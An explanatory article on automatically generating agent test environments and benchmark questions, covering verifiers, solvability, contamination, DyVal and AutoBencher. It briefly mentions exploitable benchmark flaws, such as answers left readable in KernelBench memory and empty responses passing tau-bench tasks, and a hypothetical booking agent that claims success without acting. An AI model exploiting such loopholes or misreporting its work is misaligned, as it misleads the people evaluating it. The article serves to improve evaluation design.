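# Automatically generating interactive environments for testing AI agents, compared with generating benchmark questions

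## What a benchmark question and an agent environment each contain

A benchmark is a set of tests that researchers use to compare AI systems or versions of the same system. Most benchmarks for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have consisted of questions. The model reads a prompt and writes one response, and a program compares the response with a stored answer. Developers now also use these models as agents. An agent repeatedly takes an action, such as running a command, clicking a button or editing a file, and uses the result to choose the next one. To test an agent, somebody has to build an environment where it can take these actions.

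People used to write nearly all such tests by hand. Increasingly, they are written by a program or another language model, which researchers call the generator to distinguish it from the model being tested. Generating a question is easier than generating an environment, mainly because a question has few parts.

### The parts of a question

*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a static benchmark as a set of input prompts, a set of expected outputs, and a scoring function that compares a model's outputs with the expected ones. A static item is a single question from such a benchmark.

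A benchmark prompt might list five deliveries that arrived 0, 3, 12, 0 and 45 minutes after the promised time, with the rule that a delivery counts as on time if it is no more than 15 minutes late. The question is what share of the deliveries was on time. Four of the five were on time, so the answer key holds 80%. The scoring rule might extract the number from the response and compare it with 80.

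Even a rule this simple can give wrong results. If it only searches for the characters "80", it passes "not 80% but 60%" and fails "four out of five". *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a study of how evaluators score agents, gives a more extreme example, in which a check for the word "Paris" on a question about the capital of France consistently passes a response that denies Paris is the capital and names Madrid. Still, whoever wrote the delivery question can inspect all of it at a glance, because the prompt contains everything the model needs.

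### The parts of an environment

The same calculation can become a task for an agent. The agent works on the computer of a simulated parcel company and receives a one-sentence instruction to put last quarter's on-time share into the quarterly report. The instruction doesn't specify which of several delivery tables is current, when the company's financial quarters begin, or how late a delivery can be and still count as on time. The agent has to find the right table, look up the quarter's dates in a calendar and get the lateness limit from a policy memo. The correct rows again give 80%. An agent that uses an old memo with a ten-minute limit will report a lower share.

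Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, a system that generates small rule-based worlds, borrow their definition from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An environment has six parts:

E = (S, A, T, R, Ω, τ)

S is the state space, the set of all states the world can be in. For the parcel company, it covers every possible version of the company's files. A is the set of actions, such as listing a folder, querying a table or writing to a cell. The transition function T takes the current state and an action and gives the next state, so after the agent writes a new figure to the report, the report contains that figure. The observation function Ω determines how much of the state the agent sees, which may be only the output of its last command. R is the reward, say 1 for a correct report and 0 otherwise. τ is the condition that ends the run,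 for example that the agent has declared itself finished or used up fifty actions.

*Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems*, a 2015 proposal by Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues that already called for automatic generation, gives a complete environment in 21 lines. An agent starts at the point (4, 10) and has to reach (3, 3). On each turn it can change each coordinate by −1, 0 or 1, and it observes its own position and the goal's. It receives a reward of −1 for each turn it spends away from the goal and 10 when it arrives, which ends the run. The shortest route takes seven turns. If the goal were at (3.5, 3) instead, the program would still run normally, but no sequence of moves would reach the goal.

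Writers differ on what belongs to the environment and what belongs to the task. In the six-part definition, the reward is part of the environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for an essay published by the research group Epoch AI, describe a looser usage among builders of tests for language models, in which the environment is the actions plus whatever determines their effects, and each task has its own instruction and grader. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines environment and task in a single definition with three parts: a task description, an interface and a scoring function. The builders' usage is handier for generation because a single simulated office can serve hundreds of tasks. In that usage, an environment is an executable world that holds a state, accepts actions, changes accordingly and returns observations. A task is an instruction together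 with the starting state from which the agent must carry it out. A verifier is the program or judge that decides whether a run completed the task.

Testing software stores these parts as files and fields. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, uses one record format for both kinds of test. According to its *Datasets* page, only the input is required. A multiple-choice question adds the choices and the target answer, while an agent task can add a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), files to copy into it and a setup script. Harbor, a framework for agent tasks, gives each task a folder. According to its *Overview* page, the folder contains a written instruction, a recipe for building the environment, a script that solves the task, and a test script that produces the reward.

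Running an agent task requires things that asking a question does not. One complete attempt by an agent is called a rollout, and every rollout has to begin from the same state, so the environment needs a reset that erases what the previous agent did. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an incomplete clean-up in KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, which left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. The model also needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that a score always measures the model and harness together. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done. A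 booking agent may announce that the flight is booked, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

For the delivery example, the generator's work comes to this:

| What the generator must supply | As a question | As an agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The question and the 15-minute rule | One sentence naming the report and the quarter |
| Material | Five deliveries | Current and outdated tables, a calendar, old and new memos, all consistent with one another |
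| Actions and tools | None | Commands to list, read, query and write |
| Transition rule | None | Code that carries out each command and returns realistic errors |
| Observations | The whole prompt at once | The output of each command |
| Starting state and reset | None | A saved copy of the company's files, restored before every rollout |
| Ending condition | One response | A signal from the agent, or fifty actions |
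| Correct outcome | 80% | 80% in the right cell, with the other files intact |
| Scoring | A comparison of two numbers | A verifier that reads the files afterwards |
| Evidence that it can be done | Redo the sum from the prompt | Carry out a solution from the starting state |

The rows also depend on one another. If the generator changes the threshold in the memo, it must also change the correct outcome, the verifier and the stored solution.

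### When a task is solvable

A task is solvable if some sequence of allowed actions, chosen using only what the agent can observe, fulfils the instruction within the step limit. This doesn't depend on whether the verifier accepts the outcome. If the report file is read-only, no allowed action completes the delivery task. If the generator left out the memo, the agent can still write 80%, but only as a guess, because nothing it can observe supports a 15-minute limit. If the task takes at least sixty actions to complete honestly and the limit is fifty, even the most able agent can't solve it.

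In a large world, determining whether any sequence of actions completes a task can take too much computation, so builders look for evidence about each task instead. Verified solvability means having evidence that a task can be completed, beyond the generator labeling it solvable. The most common kind is a reference solution, a stored script or sequence of actions meant to complete the task. Harbor's *Task Structure* page describes an "Oracle agent" that runs the stored script in the environment to check the task. Anthropic's guide recommends a reference solution for every task, to prove that the task is solvable and show that the graders work.

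A script that passes the verifier does not prove that an agent can solve the task. Suppose the memo is missing, but the generator, which has the threshold, wrote 15 minutes into its script. The script runs, the report shows 80%, and the verifier accepts it, but an agent without the threshold still cannot solve the task. A related problem occurred in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. The original programmer's fix passes, but a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Strictly, this task is solvable and its verifier is at fault, though the builder could repair it either by loosening the tests or by putting the name in the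 instruction.

An executed solution is good evidence that the end state is reachable, but weaker evidence that an agent could work out how to reach it from the instruction alone. People can test this by attempting the task without seeing the solution. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long office and professional jobs on a desktop computer, two annotators independently completed every task, and the builders revised or removed tasks that were infeasible or ambiguous. This check is thorough but slow, because the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

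### Three failures behind the same zero

A verifier can give a false pass by accepting a wrong outcome, or a false fail by rejecting a right one. If the delivery verifier looks only for "80%" in the report, an agent that guessed that figure gets a false pass, and one that wrote "0.8" gets a false fail. *OSWorld 2.0* gives an example of a false pass from route planning, where the user asks for the shortest walking route and a verifier that checks only the waypoints would also accept a driving route.

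An agent can get a false pass by doing nothing. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated customers, some of whom ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable airline ticket. The correct outcome in these tasks is a refusal. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model.

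A score of zero can mean that the agent was too weak, that the task was impossible, or that the verifier was wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks of web and desktop work to find out how often each occurs. Two language models read every record, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. They counted 122 genuine failures, 16 false fails, 7 broken tasks and 5 unclear cases. In one false fail, the agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations the user wanted. One of the broken tasks asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

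About 15% of the recorded failures were not the agent's fault (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The rate varied by benchmark. WorkArena, which checks specific database records, had no detected errors in 24 cases, while WebArena, which relies mainly on matching text, had 5 false failures in 23. The sample included only failures, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of false passes.

Tasks that look hardest are much more likely to be bad. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts each, and found material faults in 59.4% of them, although experts had already screened the whole set. Anthropic's rule of thumb is similar in that if a strong model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is most likely broken. A generator that keeps the tasks that the best models fail will therefore collect broken tasks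 along with hard ones.

High scores do not rule out broken tasks either. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark whose makers use a program to extract tasks from the histories of software projects, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. If only 70% are sound, a model that scores 80% passed some of the broken ones too, whether because the tests were too lenient or because it guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer.

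### Why people automate the work

One reason to create new tests is contamination, which means that test material has appeared in the tested model's training data. Chen and colleagues count both exact copies and light rewordings, though they note that researchers dispute whether rewordings should count. SWE-bench Verified provides unusually direct evidence of contamination. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests depended on a parameter that the description did not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which software version had introduced it. A generator can produce tasks that did not exist when the model was trained.

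Tests also become too easy. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation. Keeping the test data private made little difference. Curation by experts did seem to help, but the curated benchmarks also differed in age, which may account for some of the effect. This result counts somewhat against automation, because new questions address the problem of memorised answers but may be no harder than the old ones.

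The most obvious reason to generate tasks automatically is the labour of making them by hand. The 130 web-research tasks of *Mind2Web 2* (2025) took at least 1,000 hours of human work, nearly eight hours each. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 40 hours per task for its hand-made programming tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that turned 338 candidates into 242 finished tasks (71.6%), using 1.77 worker hours per finished task, including time spent on rejected candidates. Comparing these last two figures slightly overstates the pipeline's advantage, because FrontierCode counts the time of experienced programmers and the pipeline counts the running time of parallel automated jobs. Neither figure measures the quality of the tasks. The *OSWorld 2.0* team tried having a language model propose tasks, but the results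 had unrealistic files, shallow workflows and scoring that overlooked valid alternative solutions. The team kept the method as a source of ideas, and its annotators produced about 90% of the final set.

The same generators now supply training environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well, so a lab needs many tasks. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Li and colleagues offer their generator for both training and evaluation. This complicates evaluation, because a model trained on thousands of a generator's tasks may have learned the patterns they share, which would make a new task from the same generator less unfamiliar than its creation date suggests.

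## Generating questions with a program: DyVal

An ordinary program can draw random numbers, arrange them into a problem, compute the answer and print the question. In *DyVal*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built such a program for reasoning problems. They suspected that models had memorised published benchmarks, and they wanted a test that could get harder as models improved.

### From a graph to a question

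Zhu and colleagues write their method as A = F(G(C)). C is a set of constraints, G is an algorithm that generates a random problem within those constraints, and F is a description function that turns the problem into English. Some constraints keep the problem valid, for example by ruling out division by zero, and others set its complexity.

The problem is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points (nodes) connected by one-way links that never form a loop. Five of DyVal's seven tasks use tree-shaped graphs. The leaves, at the bottom of the tree, hold given values. Each node above them combines the values of the nodes directly below it, and the root at the top holds the final result. The other two tasks use general graphs, which don't have this hierarchy.

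- Arithmetic asks for the value of the root. The leaves are whole numbers from 1 to 10.
- Linear equations asks for x and y in a pair of equations, where the model may first have to work out a coefficient from a tree.
- Boolean logic combines true and false values with "and", "or" and "not".
- Deductive logic uses if-then rules. If A implies B and A is false, B remains undetermined and the answer is "N/A".
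- Abductive logic runs such rules backwards, from a known conclusion to one of the premises.
- Reachability asks whether the links lead from one node to another.
- Maximum-sum path asks for the route between two nodes whose values add up to the most.

The generator can make a problem more complex in four ways: making a tree deeper or wider, giving a general graph more nodes and links, adding random links, or inserting irrelevant sentences. It can also describe the nodes in a different order, such as root first or shuffled. When Zhu and colleagues varied these settings one at a time for GPT-3.5, greater depth lowered its accuracy on trees the most.

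### One arithmetic item, built by hand

Suppose the constraints ask for a tree of depth 3 and width 2, meaning three levels with two children under each node. The program starts at the top and picks multiplication for the root, then division and addition for the two nodes below it. It draws 8, 2, 5 and 3 for the leaves. DyVal gives its nodes three-letter names, so the tree looks like this:

```
               aag = aac × aaf
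              /               \
    aac = aaa ÷ aab      aaf = aad + aae
       /      \             /      \
  aaa = 8   aab = 2    aad = 5   aae = 3
```

The values then pass up the tree: 8 ÷ 2 = 4, 5 + 3 = 8, and 4 × 8 = 32. The description function writes one stock sentence per node and adds the question:

> The value of aaa is 8. The value of aab is 2. aac gets its value by dividing aaa by aab. The value of aad is 5. The value of aae is 3. aaf gets its value by adding aad and aae. aag gets its value by multiplying aac and aaf. Compute the result of aag.

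The full prompt also requires the model to give its result to a precision of 0.01% and to put it between angle brackets, where the scoring program can find it.

The program calculates each node as it builds the tree, so the completed tree already has the answer, 32, at its root, and nobody has to solve the problem afterwards. If the program draws a 6 instead of the 5, the same code gives 36. The calculation also shows that the question can be answered, because the prompt contains every number used in the calculation. For an agent task such as the parcel company's report, computing the answer would not be enough to show that the task can be done.

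Even when DyVal calculates an answer correctly, the scoring can be wrong. Zhu and colleagues print one maximum-sum problem about finding the best route between two nodes that have no route between them. The stored answer is "N/A", but the prompt, unlike the arithmetic prompt, doesn't include that reply, so a model that correctly answered "no path" would presumably be marked wrong. As printed, their scoring formula for numerical answers divides the size of the error by the correct value and accepts any result below a small threshold. When the correct value is negative, the result is also negative, so practically any wrong answer would pass, though the code may well avoid this.

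### How often two items coincide

To show that the questions are new, Zhu and colleagues calculate the probability that two independently generated trees are identical. For trees of depth d and width w, with k possible operations and n possible leaf values, their theorem gives:

P = 1 / (k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1)))

One exponent is the number of leaves in a tree, w^(d−1), and the other is the number of nodes above them. Two trees are identical only if every operation matches, each with probability 1/k, and every leaf matches, each with probability 1/n.

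With 6 possible operations, 10 possible values, a depth of 4 and a width of 2, the tree has 7 operations and 8 leaves. The probability is then 1/(6^7 × 10^8), or about 3.6 × 10^−14 (one in 28 trillion). Zhu and colleagues put it at around 10^−15, roughly 36 times lower than their own formula gives, but both figures are negligible.

A more serious problem is that the formula gives every operation two children. Squaring and taking a square root need only one number, and in the printed examples those nodes have a single child. The resulting trees are smaller and coincide far more often. Suppose the program picks among four two-number operations and two one-number operations with equal probability. If c(d) is the probability that two trees of depth d match, then c(1) = 1/10 and

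c(d) = (4c(d−1)² + 2c(d−1)) / 36

For depth 4, this gives about one in 48,000. A set of 500 questions contains 124,750 pairs, so two or three pairs would probably consist of identical questions. Most of the repeats would be tiny problems, such as squaring 7 three times in a row.

For general graphs with n nodes, the theorem's bound is 1/(n − 1)!, which is about 8 × 10^−18 for 20 nodes. For 7 nodes, the smallest size in the experiments, the bound is 1 in 720, although the true probability should be lower because nodes can have several links.

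Apart from such small cases, a model is unlikely to have seen a particular DyVal question before, though it may well have seen others of the same type. Every arithmetic item uses the same few operations and stock sentences, so a model that has learned the procedure can apply it to all of them. In *BeyondBench*, a later generator of algorithmic puzzles, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) argue that learning a general method from similar problems is genuine learning, which their test is meant to measure.

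That is reasonable if the aim is to measure skill at those puzzles, but the skill may not extend much further. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, generate problems about arguments that new evidence can overturn. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on some of these problems. The share of new problems from the same generator that it solved completely rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, but its scores on thirteen outside benchmarks changed by between −0.8 and +5.4 points.

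### The experiments of 2023

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models at four levels of complexity, D1 to D4, using 500 problems per dataset and repeating each test three times. For most tree tasks, D1 meant a depth of 2 and D4 a depth of 4. The general graphs grew from 7 nodes to 20. These are the percentages of correct answers from the two best models, in their June 2023 versions, when the description started from the leaves:

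| Task | GPT-4, D1 | GPT-4, D4 | GPT-3.5, D1 | GPT-3.5, D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 79.3 | 95.0 | 72.4 |
| Linear equations | 56.3 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 13.8 |
| Boolean logic | 100.0 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Deductive logic | 100.0 | 96.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Reachability | 83.7 | 63.0 | 59.5 | 49.4 |
| Maximum-sum path | 37.3 | 16.7 | 29.5 | 5.1 |

In abductive logic, GPT-4 fell from 93.5% at D1 to 64.7% at D3, while GPT-3.5 improved from 37.9% to 56.1%.

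GPT-3.5's apparent decline on the reachability test in the table probably reflects a falling share of questions whose correct answer was "True", rather than weaker reasoning. On a version with equal numbers of true and false answers, it answered "True" every time and scored 50% at every level. The prompt also had a large effect on scores. At D4, showing GPT-3.5 three worked examples raised its reachability score from 49.4% to 81.8% but lowered its deductive logic score from 56.4% to 35.9%.

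Four of the smaller models scored zero or almost zero on everything. They included phi-1.5 and WizardMath-13B, which had done well on published benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that contamination or poor training data may be the reason. But guessing "True" or "False" should get many of the Boolean questions right, so a score of zero there suggests that the models weren't answering in the required format.

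The researchers also recruited 82 people with at least a bachelor's degree, each of whom attempted five D4 problems from each mathematical and logical dataset. (Their table of participants' backgrounds adds up to 100 people, without explanation.) GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beat the human average on most tasks, though GPT-4 struggled with linear equations and abductive logic. This is weak evidence that the models reasoned better than people, because keeping track of a dozen quantities with names like "aaf" and "aan" is tedious for a person. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that such problems are harder for humans than for language models.

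### Later generators and their checkers

DyVal's stock sentences are dull, so Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to turn an arithmetic item into a realistic word problem. To represent the square root of 4, GPT-4 described a warehouse where four special crates took up the space of two once stacked. Zhu and colleagues left this method for future work because they had no good way to check that the story made sense and still matched the calculation. DyVal's successor, *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024), nevertheless replaced the graphs with language-model agents that rewrite existing problems. The systems AutoBencher and BenchAgents also use language models to write questions.

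Other researchers also generate questions with programs, but with more kinds of puzzles and stricter checks. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators, each with its own verifier, for problems ranging from algebra to games. A generator takes difficulty settings and a random seed, a number that fixes its random choices so that others can recreate the same puzzle. Some generators also include a solver. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), which uses several of these puzzles, describes a setting that keeps a puzzle only if the solver finds a solution within a given search depth.

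*RLVE* (2025) similarly combines a question template, a problem generator and a verifier, and sets the difficulty with an integer. In its sorting problem, a higher number produces a longer list. *Reasoning Core* (2026) instead has a continuous difficulty setting, which can control the depth of a proof or the length of a plan. *TRON* (2026) extends the approach to 520 kinds of visual problem. These papers call their generators "environments", as is usual in reinforcement learning, but a sorting problem is still a static item. Stojanovski and colleagues list the lack of multi-turn tasks as a limitation of their library.

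Srivastava and colleagues criticise DyVal for not checking that each problem has either a unique answer or a complete list of acceptable answers. This check matters little for arithmetic, since a tree evaluates to a single number. It does matter for puzzles such as N-Queens, where the task is to place n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. Many board sizes have several solutions, so BeyondBench uses a solver to list them all and accepts any of them.

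BeyondBench also limits the size of problems so that each solution fits within the model's maximum output. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at 12 tokens per move. This limit serves the same purpose as ensuring that an agent's task fits within its step limit.

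ArgGYM's verifier is closer to one for agents. In half of its twelve tasks, the model must change a set of rules and preferences to produce a particular result, such as making a justified claim lose. Many changes can work, so the program applies the model's proposal, recalculates which claims stand and checks the result. A bug in this program could corrupt both the problems and the scores, so Deveci and colleagues compared it with a second, separately written program. The two agreed on the status of every claim across 11,400 evaluations. They differed in how they identify rules with the same content, but rescoring the models with the second program changed no overall score by more than 0.1 points.

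### How newer models do

On the hard settings of Reasoning Gym in 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.5%. From the easy to the hard settings, o3-mini's score fell by 71.9 points on code and 33.8 on graph problems. On BeyondBench, GPT-5 scored 97.3% on the easy problems and 71.7% on the hard ones. GPT-5 used tools such as code execution for these results, and its overall accuracy was 16.8 points lower without them.

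Scores from 2026 are higher on some generators, though the puzzles differ too much for a direct comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 82.4% of ArgGYM's problems, including 88.1% of those in the first five levels and 76.5% of those in the last five. Deveci and colleagues did not test proprietary models from OpenAI or Anthropic. On *MechReasoner* (2026), which tests reasoning about physical mechanisms, GPT-5.5 scored 19.6 to 75.0 points lower on the most complex problems than on the simplest across all six task families.

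DyVal's levels measure the size of a problem, but larger problems are not always harder for models. For *NOLLI*, a set of English and Korean puzzles, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) adjusted each generator until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, got about 75% of the easy puzzles right, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. In 7 of the 15 puzzle types, the hard puzzles were no larger than the easy ones. Srivastava and colleagues tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS on sums in which letters stand for digits, and its score rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. They suggest that such puzzles can become easier when there is more structure to work with. Researchers therefore have to test models to find out how hard DyVal's problems are.

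Questions generated by programs can also show how much old benchmarks overstate a model's ability. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to convert an existing problem into a template, a generator of valid inputs and a program that computes the answer. Together, these produce new versions of the problem. For problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.46% on the originals to 70.25% on the new versions. Accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K, a widely circulated set of easy school problems, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely used. The rewriting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, and the models' familiarity with the original problems is a more plausible cause.

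Experts found no errors in the 209 new competition-level versions they checked. The results were worse when Cheng and colleagues had the language model make problems harder, because there was no longer a known answer to test the program against. The experts at first accepted 1,733 of the 2,299 harder problems (75.4%), and repairs raised the usable share to 95.1%. Some of the faulty programs mishandled boundary cases. Other problems could be read in two ways, but the program calculated only one answer.

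## Generating questions with language models: AutoBencher and BenchAgents

DyVal calculates the answer to every question it produces, but it can produce only the seven kinds of question that Zhu and colleagues programmed. A language model can write questions about almost anything. However, it may get the answers wrong, and the questions it writes from memory are often too easy for other models.

Two systems from 2024 deal with these problems differently. AutoBencher gives the model that writes the questions a source to take answers from, then searches for topics on which other models score poorly. In BenchAgents, a language model writes programs and prompts that generate and check the questions, and a person corrects them.

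### What AutoBencher looks for

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, treat the making of a benchmark as an optimisation problem. They define a good set of questions in numbers and then search for the topic that scores best. A topic is a short description, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution". If v is the list of the tested models' accuracies on a topic, the measures are:

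- Salience: 1 if the topic is important enough to test and 0 otherwise. In history, economics and science, a topic qualifies if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. In mathematics, the researchers decide by hand.
- Difficulty = 1 − max(v), the error rate of the best model.
- Separability = mean(|v − mean(v)|), the average distance of the models from their mean accuracy.
- Novelty = 1 − RankCorr(v̂, v), where v̂ holds the accuracies that a linear regression predicts from the models' scores on existing benchmarks. If the old scores already predict the new ranking, novelty is close to zero.

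Among the salient topics, the search tries to maximise

Novelty + β₁ × Difficulty + β₂ × Separability

Li and colleagues set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10, because separability is usually a small number.

Suppose models A, B, C and D get 52%, 56%, 50% and 42% of the questions on a topic right. Difficulty is one minus the best model's accuracy, or 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. The mean accuracy is 50%, and the models lie 2, 6, 0 and 8 points away from it, an average of 4 points, so separability is 0.04. If the older benchmarks predict the order A, B, C, D, the actual order differs only in that B beats A. The Spearman rank correlation between the two orders is 0.8, so novelty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The topic's total is 0.2 + 0.44 + 10 × 0.04 = 1.04.

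One weakness of novelty as a target is that noise also produces it. Wrong answer keys or too few questions can change the ranking of models, just as a real gap in knowledge can. With 50 questions per topic, the standard deviation of the novelty score was about 0.095. Li and colleagues reduced it to 0.035 by generating 300 to 500 questions on the winning topic.

### The search loop

The question writer is GPT-4 Turbo. For each subject, the search runs like this:

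1. GPT-4 proposes five topics.
2. The salience test removes the unimportant ones.
3. GPT-4 writes 50 questions with answers on each remaining topic.
4. A weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers the questions, and GPT-4 judges whether its responses match the key.
5. The program adds each topic and its accuracy to a running list, which GPT-4 reads before it proposes the next five.

The list might show 90% for important events of the Second World War, 93% for key figures of the industrial revolution and 70% for the history of science. This could lead GPT-4 to look for more topics like the last one. After eight rounds, all 17 models in the study answer the small question sets, and the program calculates the full objective for every topic. GPT-4 then writes a larger set on the topic that scores best. The program considers novelty and separability only at this final stage because they require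 results from all the models.

The feedback made the questions much harder. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for difficult topics without showing it any accuracies, the best model's error rate on the resulting history set was 25.7%, compared with 44.0% for the full search. In science it was 14.4%, compared with 47.5%.

### Asking questions that the writer could not answer

Questions that a model writes from memory can only cover facts it learned in training, and other strong models probably learned them too. Li and colleagues therefore give GPT-4 privileged information, meaning facts or tools that the tested models lack. For history, economics and science, GPT-4 receives the most relevant Wikipedia articles, so it can copy a date that the tested model has to recall.

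For mathematics, GPT-4 writes Python code along with each question, and the code's output becomes the answer. For tests in languages other than English, GPT-4 first writes the question and answer in English, because models tend to reason better in English, and a translation model then translates both.

When GPT-4 wrote economics questions without Wikipedia articles, they were too easy for comparing strong models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo both answered all of them correctly, and the median model got 95% right. When GPT-4 used the articles to write the questions, the best model missed 32.1%.

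However, GPT-4 can leave out context from the article that a question needs. One of the printed science questions asks for the carbon isotope ratio "of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal", and its answer key is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". The question makes sense only to someone who has the article open. Another question asks what major advantage Fordism brought to industrial production. The key lists only saving manpower, though lower prices would also be a reasonable answer. The parcel company's missing memo caused the same problem.

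Using Python prevents calculation errors, but it doesn't ensure that a question is worth asking. One of the printed examples asks for the probability of drawing an odd number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and then an even number from 2, 4, 6 and 8. The given answer of 1 is correct, but the question is trivial because the first set contains only odd numbers and the second only even numbers.

### Results against tests written by people

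Li and colleagues compared their sets with existing benchmarks, including MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They also paid crowd workers to write questions on the topics that AutoBencher had found. These are the best model's error rates:

| Subject | Existing benchmark | AutoBencher | Crowd workers, same topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10.3% | 44.0% | 26.9% |
| Economics | 5.6% | 32.1% | 13.0% |
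| Science | 40.0% | 47.5% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics | 38.6% | 51.4% | not tested |
| Other languages | 60.6% | 11.3% | not tested |

In Li and colleagues' figures, novelty rose in all five subjects, but the questions in other languages became much easier and separability fell in mathematics. They nonetheless write that their improvements held in every domain.

The comparison with MMLU exaggerates the effect of the search, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer but has to produce the answers to AutoBencher's questions itself. The crowd workers' questions allow a fairer comparison. They account for about half of the rise in difficulty in history and just over a quarter in economics, but in science they were easier than the existing benchmark. The rest of the difficulty came from how GPT-4 wrote its questions, perhaps because it chose more obscure details and perhaps because some questions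 were faulty.

The crowd workers' questions also help to check AutoBencher's surprising results. Gemini Pro ranked sixth of the 17 models on the existing economics tests but fifteenth on both GPT-4's and the crowd workers' questions about Fordism, so its weakness on that topic looks genuine. It also ranked sixth on the existing history tests, but sixteenth on GPT-4's questions about secret societies and eighth on the crowd workers' questions. Most of that drop therefore seems to have depended on GPT-4's particular questions.

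Each run of AutoBencher used around 750,000 tokens and cost about $15. Testing all 17 models, first to choose the topic and then on the final set, added about $45 in fees and an hour and a half on one graphics processor. The total is still far less than the thousands of dollars that an expert-written set often costs.

### What searching for difficulty does to errors

People who checked AutoBencher's answers found about 5% of them wrong, with rates of about 3% in mathematics and economics and 7% in history and science. This is a narrow measure of quality. Except in mathematics, the checkers compared each answer with a Wikipedia passage, so they could miss unclear questions, questions with several good answers, and errors in the article itself. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that other benchmarks had inherited mistakes from older ones, sometimes across many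 generated variants.

An error rate of a few per cent matters more than it seems to, because researchers mainly look at the questions that models miss. Li and colleagues put the share of wrong keys in history at 6.7%. In a set of 100 history questions, the best model loses 44 marks. If it gave the true answer to all 6.7 questions with a wrong key, then 6.7/44, or 15%, of its apparent mistakes would be the key's. (One of their tables assigns 7.2% to history, which would make it 16%.)

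Searching for difficult topics can also increase the number of wrong answer keys. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions on each of two topics, but GPT-4's keys are wrong for 2% of the questions on the first topic and 14% on the second. If a wrong key never matches the model's response, the model scores 78.4% on the first topic and 68.8% on the second. The program would record the second topic as harder, and GPT-4 would propose more topics like it.

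AutoBencher's results are compatible with this, though four subjects are too few to be conclusive. History and science were harder than economics and had about twice as many wrong answer keys. Mathematics was the hardest subject, but only 3% of its keys were wrong, presumably because code had calculated them.

The effect is stronger when a builder selects single questions. Let e be the share of wrong keys before selection and f the share of sound questions that a model fails. If the model also fails every question with a wrong key, then among the questions it fails, the share with wrong keys is

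e / (e + (1 − e) × f)

If 5% of questions have wrong answer keys, and a model is marked wrong on all of those and fails 44% of the sound questions, then 11% of the questions it fails have wrong keys. That share rises to 21% for a model that fails 20% of the sound questions, and to 51% for one that fails only 5%. A filter that keeps the questions a model fails therefore keeps a larger proportion of bad questions as models improve.

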